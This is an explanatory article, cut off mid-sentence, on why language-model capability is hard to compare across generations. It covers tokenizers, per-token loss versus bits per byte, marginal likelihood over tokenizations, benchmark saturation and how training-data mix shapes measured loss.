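# Comparing the capability of AI models across generations when tokenizers, training data and tests change

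## What has to be compared, and what changes between generations

Comparing AI models across generations means determining whether a newer model is more capable than an older one, and by how much, when the two were built and tested differently. The problem is greatest for large language models, the systems behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, because their developers release new versions every few months. Companies and governments use these comparisons to decide which safeguards a new model needs, to judge whether progress is speeding up, and to check whether a model has reached a level at which its developer promised further action. The usual numbers are not directly comparable across generations, and the first reason is that the units in which a language model handles text can change.

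### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define a language model as a machine-learning model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" a fair amount of probability and "refrigerator" very little. In practice, models usually predict tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a set called its vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an ID number, and the model receives text as a sequence of these numbers.

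There is no single right way to split text into tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "dog" and "s". Splitting the word lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog", but the model then has to combine that with the plural. Most tokenizers get their vocabularies by counting. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, keeps merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so common words end up as single tokens and rare ones in pieces. The 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* have vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens.

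OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows how the company's own tokenizers cut the same short texts (␣ marks a space):

| Text | Tokenizer | Split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiktoken is great! | cl100k_base (GPT-4) | t · ik · token · ␣is · ␣great · ! | 6 |
| tiktoken is great! | o200k_base (GPT-4o) | t · ikt · oken · ␣is · ␣great · ! | 6 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | r50k_base (GPT-3) | 2 · ␣+ · ␣2 · ␣= · ␣4 | 5 |
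| 2 + 2 = 4 | cl100k_base (GPT-4) | 2 · ␣+ · ␣ · 2 · ␣= · ␣ · 4 | 7 |

To measure how well a model predicts, a tester runs it over a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$.

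Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) works through this calculation for the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The text is a short story about unicorns in the Andes who speak perfect English. After "spoke perfect", GPT-2 gave "English" a probability of about 65% and "Spanish" 18%. The next word in the story is "English", which adds about 0.4 nats to the total; "Spanish" would have added 1.7. The word "unicorns" is two tokens, "unic" and "orns". The first "unic" adds almost 8 nats, since few stories about scientists turn to unicorns, and "orns" adds almost nothing, because hardly anything else can follow "unic". The average over the whole text is 2.91 nats per token, a perplexity of 18.3, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 18 tokens at each step. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability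 would have a perplexity of 50,257.

Those easily predicted second halves of words make per-token scores misleading when comparing two models. If two models each give the whole string "2 + 2 = 4" a probability of one in a thousand, they predict it equally well, and the total loss is 6.9 nats for both. Spread over five tokens, that is 1.38 nats each and a perplexity of 4.0; spread over seven, it is 0.99 nats each and a perplexity of 2.7. The model with the finer tokenizer therefore looks better only because it splits the string into more tokens. Dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes gives bits per byte, which removes this distortion.

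Jurafsky and Martin add two cautions that apply whatever the unit. First, the test text must stay out of the training data, or the model will assign it probabilities that are too high. Second, perplexity is what they call an intrinsic measure, which evaluates a model independently of any application. To learn whether better prediction helps with a task, researchers have to test the model on that task.

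### What changes from one model to the next

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3, two well-known open models, cannot isolate the effect of their tokenizers, because the models also differ in training data, length of training and architecture. They therefore trained 14 small models that were identical except for the tokenizer, and the models still performed notably differently on standard benchmarks. But training on the same number of tokens meant training on different amounts of text. Each model's roughly 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text with the tokenizer that splits text most finely, and 471 with the one from Google's Gemma 2.

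Commercial developers do change vocabularies between successive models. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer that splits the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 did. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Claude Sonnet 5 likewise splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6.

Both main stages of training also change between generations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which is newer and different for each generation. In post-training, the developer adjusts the pretrained model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and solve problems, often by rewarding good outputs. Post-training doesn't necessarily improve every skill. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training.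 The company also warns that Opus 4.7 takes literally some instructions that earlier models interpreted loosely, so old prompts can give unexpected results. A tester who keeps an old prompt may therefore understate the new model's capability, but rewriting the prompt changes the test.

A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it does, meaning the text it generates for itself before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists several results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. The model got 22% without reasoning, 47% with a budget of 16,000 tokens, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found a comparable spread on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its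 highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model from the same family, scores 36 at full effort, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the effort setting.

Tools matter in the same way. The firm's current version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, lets models run Python code, so its scores don't belong in the same series as scores earned without that help. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the prompts, tools, surrounding software and reasoning budget used to draw out a model's performance, and every score depends on both the model and its elicitation.

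### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. It works best when the models being compared succeed on some items and fail on others. In Epoch AI's data, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 reached 91% on OTIS Mock AIME in August 2025. GSM8K had little room left to show progress beyond GPT-4, while OTIS Mock AIME had room but was too hard to measure much of GPT-4's ability.

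A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, describes tests meant to last for years as saturating in months. It reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to be hard for AI. The true ceiling may also be below 100% because some questions are faulty. The same chapter cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on one mathematics benchmark to 42% on GSM8K.

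How common saturation is depends on the threshold used. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. For each, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error to get a ratio $R$, then computed an index $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

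The count of 29 calls for some caution. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the assumed noise large. For example, if the top five models score between 86% and 90% on a test of 1,000 items, the paper's default setting gives an index of 0.79, in the "high" band, but using all 1,000 items in the formula gives an index below 0.001. In the paper's own checks, the ranking of benchmarks held up well under such changes, but most benchmarks moved to a different band. The index also measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster. When they cluster far below the ceiling, which the paper calls stagnation, a new kind of model may spread them out again.

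Testers respond to saturation by replacing the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam, which were all prominent measures of frontier models not long ago. In October 2026, nine months after the previous major version of its index, the firm removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three more. The best open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone can download or soon will be able to, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Only four of the new version's nine benchmarks were unchanged, so the nine-point difference should not be read as ground that open models lost over time. The firm launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to track models on one continuous scale.

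### Better, how much better, and good enough

A single score can blur three different questions, which are whether model B is better than model A, how much better it is, and whether it has passed some fixed level. GPT-5 scored 91% on a competition mathematics test and GPT-4 scored 1%, which shows that GPT-5 is better, at least at competition mathematics. The scores are a poor guide to how much better, because 1% is close to the bottom of the test and a far weaker model could have scored the same. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 3% on the same test, although GPT-4 beats it by 92% to 82% on GSM8K. The 91% score also can't show whether GPT-5 has passed a fixed level until somebody has established what a model with that score can do outside the test.

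Some safety decisions require only a ranking of models by capability. Anthropic chose to try new cyber safeguards on less capable models before broadly releasing any models in the class of Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful at the time. Opus 4.7 was the first of these less capable models. Anthropic later gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it judged Sonnet 5 weaker at cyber tasks than either, and all three well below Mythos 5. This reasoning works if the ranking is correct for the relevant skill. Rankings of general ability are less reliable because they depend on how benchmarks are weighted. Six different models lead at least one of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, and Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra overall by only 58 to 57, so different weights could plausibly reverse their order.

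Measuring the pace of progress requires a unit that means the same thing at every point on the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, describes these capabilities in the second half of its title as "getting harder to measure". Pace is hard to measure partly because changes in percentage scores can be read in two ways. Imagine successive models, a year apart, scoring 50%, 80% and 92% on a benchmark. The gains shrink from 30 points to 12, which looks like a slowdown. But the failure rate falls from 50% to 20% to 8%, a cut of three fifths each year, which looks like steady progress. We can't tell from the scores alone which reading is right.

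A safety commitment that takes effect at a capability threshold depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level, regardless of which model is ahead. That level must stay the same while testers swap benchmarks and developers change elicitation, and it must correspond to some real capacity for harm. A drift of a few points in the scale does not affect a comparison of two models measured on the same day, but it can move a model over the threshold or keep it under.

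### From loss to decision

Getting from a trained model to any of these answers takes several steps. The first is to measure loss per token, which is comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. Normalizing the loss by the length of the text makes it comparable across tokenizers, though it still depends on which text the tester picked and whether either model had trained on it. Benchmark scores measure performance on tasks, and their relationship to loss has to be established empirically. Because old and new models have often been tested on different benchmarks, analysts then fit a statistical model that places them all on a common scale. The main tool is item response theory, borrowed from educational testing, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same set of answers. Finally, a developer or regulator attaches a consequence to a position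 on that scale, and has to judge how far an error in any earlier step could have shifted a model's position.

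## Tokenizers and bits per byte

### From loss per token to bits per byte

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of each element's probability given everything before it. If a tokenizer cuts a text into $N$ tokens, a language model therefore gives the text the probability

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, the total loss $N \times L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. The total loss measures how improbable the whole text is under the model. Dividing it by $N$ gives an average that depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, as in the "2 + 2 = 4" example.

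Bits per byte divides by the text's length in bytes instead, which is the same for every tokenizer. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte. One nat equals $1/\ln 2$ bits, or about 1.44, so for a text of $B$ bytes

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N \times L}{B \times \ln 2}$$

Suppose two models with different tokenizers predict the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
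|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B predicts the text better. B's total loss is 20 nats lower, so it gave the text a probability $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as high as A did. Bits per byte also measures how well a model's predictions could compress the text. A program using B's predictions could store this text, which normally takes 8,000 bits, in about 700.

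Researchers now routinely use bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, reports it for 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles.

Taylor and McCoy proposed a "Weighted Perplexity Benchmark" that makes the same correction but keeps the familiar scale of perplexity. They pick one tokenizer as a reference and spread every model's total loss over the number of tokens that the reference makes. If the reference makes $n_A$ tokens and model B's own tokenizer makes $n_B$, B's weighted perplexity is

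$$\text{PPL}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

They tested 18 open models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. That tokenizer split the collection into 288,768 tokens, while the one used by Mistral's Mixtral models split it into 328,704. Mixtral 8x7B had a raw perplexity of 4.10, better than Gemma 3 27B's 4.74. After weighting, Mixtral's 4.99 was slightly worse than Gemma's 4.90, so the reversal in the table above also happens with real models.

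On a single text, weighted perplexity always ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, because both rise with total loss. But it can be misleading about how far apart two models are, because the percentage difference depends on the reference tokenizer. In the worked example, B's bits per byte are 4% lower than A's, while its weighted perplexity is 8% lower if A's tokenizer is the reference and 10% lower if B's is. Percentage differences in weighted perplexity are therefore not comparable between studies that use different reference tokenizers.

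### One text, many tokenizations

So far each text has had a single tokenization, but a vocabulary usually allows many. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be one token, or "ca" and "b", or "c" and "ab", or three single letters. A model gives some probability to each version, so the probability of the string is really the sum over all of them, which statisticians call the marginal probability:

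$$P(\text{text})=\sum_{T\,\text{that spells the text}}P(T)$$

The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of splits, though the one the tokenizer itself produces is the most probable. Testers normally score only that split, because summing the probabilities of all the splits is intractable for long texts. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) makes this shortcut explicit, since its derivation has to assume that a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, which leaves out every other split.

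Leaving out the other tokenizations of a text makes a model's bits per byte look slightly too high. Researchers have to estimate the size of the error, and can do so by importance sampling, in which they draw tokenizations from a distribution that is easy to sample and weight each draw to correct for how often that distribution produces it. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this with 128 tokenizations of each document, for models they had trained on English and German news. Counting the alternatives barely changed perplexity on other news articles, but lowered it by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9% on German web text, both unlike the training data.

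Chirkova and colleagues adapted the method to work with any tokenizer and applied it to a small version of GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The error was usually below 0.5%, but for GPT-2 it reached 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on speech transcripts, and for BLOOM 1.3% on Basque and 1.0% on Urdu. Long, rare words seem to cause much of the error. In Wikipedia text, the sampling procedure gave the default tokenization a probability above 99.9% for 90% of words, but below 50% for words such as "temnospondyls".

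These figures may be too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* and found that importance sampling often significantly underestimates the sum. They agree that the default version holds most of the probability. An error of half a percent would not erase model B's 4% lead in the worked example, but it could reverse the ranking of two models that are 0.2% apart.

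Researchers disagree about what to do with the probability on the other versions. Cao and Rimell would count it, because the sum depends less on the tokenizer's choices and so is a better measure of the model. Vieira and colleagues regard it as a model error, since the non-default versions never occur in training data. They would set the probability of those versions to zero and scale up the probabilities of the default versions so that they sum to one. Either correction lowers bits per byte, though not necessarily by the same amount for every model.

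### What testers count

Two testers can use the same formula on the same text and get different answers. One reason is that they may handle the end of the text differently. Vieira and colleagues explain that the full chain rule includes the probability that the text stops where it does, which many models represent with an end-of-text token. That token adds to the loss but not to the byte count. If it adds 3 nats to the loss, it adds 0.043 bits per byte to the result for a 100-byte text and almost nothing for a long one, so a tester who scores many short texts has to treat it the same way for every model.

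Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, list several such problems from their own work. They compared two models of about 350 million parameters, one reading bytes in groups of four and the other reading tokens from an 8,000-token vocabulary. At one point their code converted the token model's loss to bits but did not divide by the number of bytes, which gave 3.20 "bits per byte" for a model whose true figure was below 1. They also scored the byte model on the first byte of each document but did not score the token model on its first token. Fixing this mismatch changed the gap between the models by at most 0.001.

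Some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it into tokens. An accented letter such as "é" can be stored as one character, which takes two bytes, or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, which takes three. Many tokenizers convert such variants to one standard form, after which the original cannot be recovered. *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026) examined the tokenizers of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found one standard form, called NFC, far more often than any other. A model whose tokenizer converts the text predicts slightly simpler text than one whose tokenizer leaves it unchanged, and the tester has to decide whether to divide by the number of bytes in the original text or in the converted text.

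A tokenizer may also have no token for a character or byte in the text. It then drops that character or byte, or replaces it with an "unknown" token, so the loss no longer covers the whole text. Meister (2026) found in *TokEval* that three of the tokenizers she had trained lacked tokens for some of the 256 possible byte values, which shifted the affected models' bits per byte on code. Bits per byte is comparable across models only when each tokenizer can reproduce the text exactly.

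### Equal context in tokens, unequal context in bytes

A model predicts better when it can use more of the preceding text. Context windows, which limit how much text a model can use at once, are usually measured in tokens, so a window of a given size holds less text if the tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces. For example, the same number of tokens can hold up to 26% less text with Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer than with its predecessor's. The same applies to token budgets in tests of AI agents.

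Maliyawala and Lisal found that the amount of context could reverse the ranking of a byte model and a token model. Their token model had trained on windows of 512 tokens, which hold about 900 bytes of code. When each model used its normal window, the byte model had about 1,866 bytes of context and beat the token model on code by 0.024 bits per byte. When both had the same context and predicted the same bytes, the token model was better by 0.056 bits per byte. In another test, they gave the token model 2,048-byte windows of code, which contained more than twice as many tokens as its training windows, and its score worsened from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte.

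Equalizing context in bytes is fairer but not neutral, because it held the byte model to less than half the context it had for code in training. A tester who wants to know how two released models compare in practice might reasonably let each use its full window, provided the tester reports that the models had different amounts of context.

### Bytes, characters and words across languages

On a single text, dividing the total loss by bytes, characters or words gives the same ranking of models, because each count is the same for every model. The choice matters when the texts differ, especially when they are in different languages.

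UTF-8 uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic one and three for most Chinese characters. Van der Goot illustrates this with the word for "children" in Danish, Ukrainian and Chinese. Imagine that a model needs 12 bits to predict the word in each language:

| | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| børn | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 12 |
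| діти | 4 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 孩子们 | 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 12 |

The model looks best at Chinese if the unit is the byte and worst if it is the character, although it predicts all three words equally well. The differences can be large over longer texts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and that Shan, another language of Myanmar, needs 3.94 times as many. If a model needed the same total number of bits for an English passage and its Burmese translation, its bits per byte would be about 3.5 times as high in English as in Burmese. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which tests tokenizers on two megabytes of text per language, warns that its samples therefore contain different amounts of content.

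Bits per character is unaffected by how many bytes UTF-8 uses for each character, but differences between writing systems still affect it. Chiu (2026) notes in *TokLens* that a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so it is naturally harder to predict. For English, the choice between bits per character and bits per byte hardly matters, since nearly every character is one byte.

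Words are a worse unit. Cao and Rimell divided by the number of space-separated words, which worked because they compared scores on the same English or German text. But Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and Arnett and colleagues point out that linguists have no widely accepted definition of a word to use instead. Their example is a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". The measure can fail badly in Japanese, where Chiu's figures show GPT-2's tokenizer producing 91.1 tokens per space-separated "word", compared with 1.6 in English.

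A comparison across languages needs translations of the same passages. Arnett and colleagues used parallel translations to compare how many tokens different languages need, and a tester could compare total bits per passage in the same way. A tester can still use bits per byte to compare two models on one fixed multilingual collection. But if a later version of the collection contains more Burmese and less English, an unchanged model's score may fall.

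### The tokenizer's head start

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this by looking at models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its loss is $\log_2 V$ bits per token, and its score is

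$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\times\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and these effects do not cancel out. On English web text, an untrained model had the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000. The method of building the vocabulary also mattered. With a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model using SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words, scored 0.88 bits per byte lower than one using ordinary byte-pair encoding.

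The advantage comes from the tokenizer's own training. Byte-pair encoding turns common strings into single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random produces common strings more often than rare ones. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length gives no such advantage, and an untrained model using it scores exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can remove this head start, making all untrained models tie, without giving up at least one of two other properties. They want it to give equal scores to systems that make equal predictions, and to give the best expected score only to the true distribution of text. Untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, so a measure with both properties must rank some of these models above others.

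Untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores in bits per byte. This seems acceptable when comparing released models, since nobody uses a model without its tokenizer and the aim is to find which complete system predicts better. It is a more serious problem for researchers who want to know how much a network learned in training.

One alternative, unigram-normalized loss, subtracts the loss of a model that predicts tokens using only how often each one occurs. Its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across 56 training runs. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of this correlation came from mixing small and large models, since larger models do better on both measures. After they removed the differences between model sizes, the correlation was 0.057. Unigram-normalized loss also averages over tokens, so it has the same problem as loss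 per token.

### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

A new tokenizer changes the unit of measurement, but it can also change how well the model learns. To separate these effects, researchers train models that are alike except for their tokenizers, though they cannot keep everything else equal. When two models train on the same number of tokens, as in the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, the one with longer tokens gets more text. When they train on the same text, it takes fewer steps and usually uses less computing power. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters.

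Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, kept computing power equal. Their tokenizer first learns parts of words and whole words in the usual way, then starts merging across spaces, so that a phrase such as "by the way" can become one token. They trained models with 8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context of about 18,260 bytes. The losses and perplexities per token in this table are approximate, calculated from the paper's bits per byte and average token lengths:

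| | Ordinary BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.46 | 6.09 |
| Loss per token | 2.31 nats | 3.16 nats |
| Perplexity | 10 | 24 |
| Bits per byte | 0.7465 | 0.7482 |
| Average score on 30 tasks | 39.8% | 43.8% |

The SuperBPE model has far worse perplexity, almost entirely because its tokens are longer. In bits per byte, the models differ by at most 0.3%, so the large advantage the SuperBPE model had before training was gone by the end. But the SuperBPE model did clearly better on the tasks. Its lead was largest on multiple-choice questions, where it averaged 9.7 points, and was only 0.3 points on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

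Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the loss is spread across tokens. The ordinary model often predicts "the", "of" and "to" as separate tokens, which is easy and lowers its average loss. When they excluded those three tokens, SuperBPE scored 0.02 bits per byte better. They suggest that tasks mostly test the harder predictions. The SuperBPE model may also have benefited from more training text. Its tokens were longer, so it covered about 41% more text with the same computing power, judging by the number of training steps. This is a benefit of the tokenizer, but it doesn't show that the model learned more from each sentence.

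The effect of a tokenizer also depends on the task. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) trained models with six existing tokenizers on the same English-centred web text, at nominal sizes of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. On English tasks the differences were small and inconsistent. Average scores on reasoning tests ranged only from 54.7% to 56.3% among the larger models, and the ranking of the small models did not reliably predict the ranking of the large ones.

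On translation, by contrast, the small model with a multilingual tokenizer did better than the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer. After further training on translated text, their average error scores were 8.7 and 9.6 respectively. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because its 256,000-token vocabulary increased its size to 566 million parameters. The large model still had nearly five times as many, so the tokenizer made a substantial difference, which a test in English alone would not have shown.

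Models that read bytes directly provide a more extreme comparison. Slagle, in *SpaceByte* (2024), gave each design the same training compute, $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and measured bits per byte on three kinds of text:

| Model | Older books | Scientific papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, GPT-2's tokenizer | 1.013 | 0.796 | 0.554 |
| Tokens, tokenizer fitted to each collection | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.508 |
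| Bytes, standard design | 1.138 | 0.909 | 0.655 |
| Bytes, SpaceByte | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

Slagle estimated that a standard byte-level model can need about ten times as much training compute to match a token-based one. SpaceByte closed this gap by running its largest layers mainly at the start of each word, where prediction is hardest. Much of the disadvantage of byte-level models therefore came from using computation in the wrong places. The two token-based models had vocabularies of the same size, but the one whose tokenizer was fitted to the dataset had 8% lower bits per byte on code.

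Maliyawala and Lisal instead trained both of their models on the same 10 billion bytes of text in the same order. With equal context, the token model did 5.2% better overall in bits per byte. It also answered 16.5% of factual questions correctly, against 7.0% for the byte model. But after extra training on tasks such as counting and reversing letters, the byte model scored 53.7% and the token model 40.0%. These results come from one training run of each model, and some parameters were initialized differently in the two runs, which could account for part of the gap.

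The broadest evidence comes from Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of models that Meister trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. Lower bits per byte was at best a weak sign of a more capable model. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming benchmarks, and +0.02 on a test of grammar. The correlations were weak partly because of noise, since scores varied across tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs.

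They also identified a more basic reason, using multiple-choice questions. The number of bits needed to predict a correct answer is the sum of the bits needed to predict that the answer will be one of those listed and the bits needed to pick the right one from the list. Accuracy depends only on the second part. Across 49 models from experiments by Meister and by Altıntaş and colleagues, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part. A model with a new tokenizer can therefore improve its bits per byte on a benchmark's answers without answering more questions correctly.

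## Training data, test text and the link from loss to capability

### The floor under each text

Bits per byte expresses two models' losses in the same unit, but the result still depends on which text the tester picked. Some text is hard to predict however good the model is. Let $P^*$ be the true distribution of some kind of text and $P$ the model's distribution. As Skeptric explains, the loss on a sample estimates the cross-entropy between the two. Cross-entropy is a sum:

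$$H(P^*,P)=H(P^*)+D(P^*\,\|\,P)$$

The entropy $H(P^*)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can have a lower average loss on such text. The divergence $D(P^*\,\|\,P)$ is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P = P^*$.

Coin tosses show how this can mislead. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so even a perfect model of it has a loss of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that wrongly assigns heads a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.64 bits on that coin, of which 0.17 bits is divergence. The flawed model has the lower loss because its coin is easier to predict.

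Code resembles the biased coin, since the rules of a programming language exclude most continuations. A contract made of standard clauses is probably easier to predict than a chat between friends. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, estimated the floors of six collections of text. They trained 88 models on each collection, all with the same tokenizer, and fitted the curve

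$$L=E+\left(a\,N^{-r}+\frac{b}{D}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as both grow, which leaves $E$ as the estimated floor. It came to 2.17 nats per token for web pages, 1.32 for mathematical and scientific text and 0.85 for code. Differences in token length may account for some of that spread, but the pattern also appears in bits per byte. In Slagle's experiments, SpaceByte's figure for code was about half its figure for older books.

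The floors are rough estimates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say they are fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that errors in them explain many of their failed predictions. Their models also read at most 512 tokens at a time, and a model with more context might reach a loss below these floors.

When two models predict the same text, the floor is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their losses, though it still affects the percentage improvement. If a new model lowers the loss from 1.05 to 0.95 nats per token on code and from 2.37 to 2.27 on web pages, the improvement is 9.5% on code and 4.2% on web pages, even though the model has removed half of the loss above the estimated floor in both cases. The floor also doesn't cancel out when a tester replaces the test text. If the new text has more code in it, an unchanged model will appear to have improved.

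### Which model is better depends on the mix

The difference in a model's loss between test texts depends heavily on its training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Llama design and 417 million parameters on different text collections, and compared them after about 8 billion tokens each. One model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and another on a version of the Pile, which mixes web pages with papers, books and code. Each had a much lower loss on its own kind of text. The C4 model's loss was 3.17 nats per token on C4 and 4.05 on the Pile, while the Pile model's was 3.71 on C4 and 2.75 on the Pile.

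A tester who wants a single number has to decide how much of each text to include:

| Share of C4 in the test | Loss of the C4 model | Loss of the Pile model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.05 | 2.75 | Pile |
| 50% | 3.61 | 3.23 | Pile |
| 71% | 3.43 | 3.43 | tie |
| 90% | 3.26 | 3.61 | C4 |
| 100% | 3.17 | 3.71 | C4 |

Neither model is better in general. The right weights depend on what the tester wants the model for, and weighting everything equally is also a choice. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also averaged losses over five collections with equal weights, and the Pile model had a lower average loss (3.41) than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages (3.58). But on five multiple-choice benchmarks, the Pile model had the higher loss on the correct answers, 4.68 against 4.04. More than two thirds of that gap came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which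 probably resemble educational web pages more than they resemble the Pile.

The most detailed evidence on domains comes from Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on a different widely used collection of text, and kept the tokenizer, the order of the data and the amount of training the same. They then measured perplexity on 546 domains, such as the 100 most popular Reddit forums and 100 programming languages. The three models trained only on web pages gave erratic results. At one point the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another set of mostly the same papers. The second set kept the LaTeX typesetting code, which the filters behind C4 had probably removed. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would have given a perplexity of about 50,000, so the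 model did much worse on the second set than even guessing would have.

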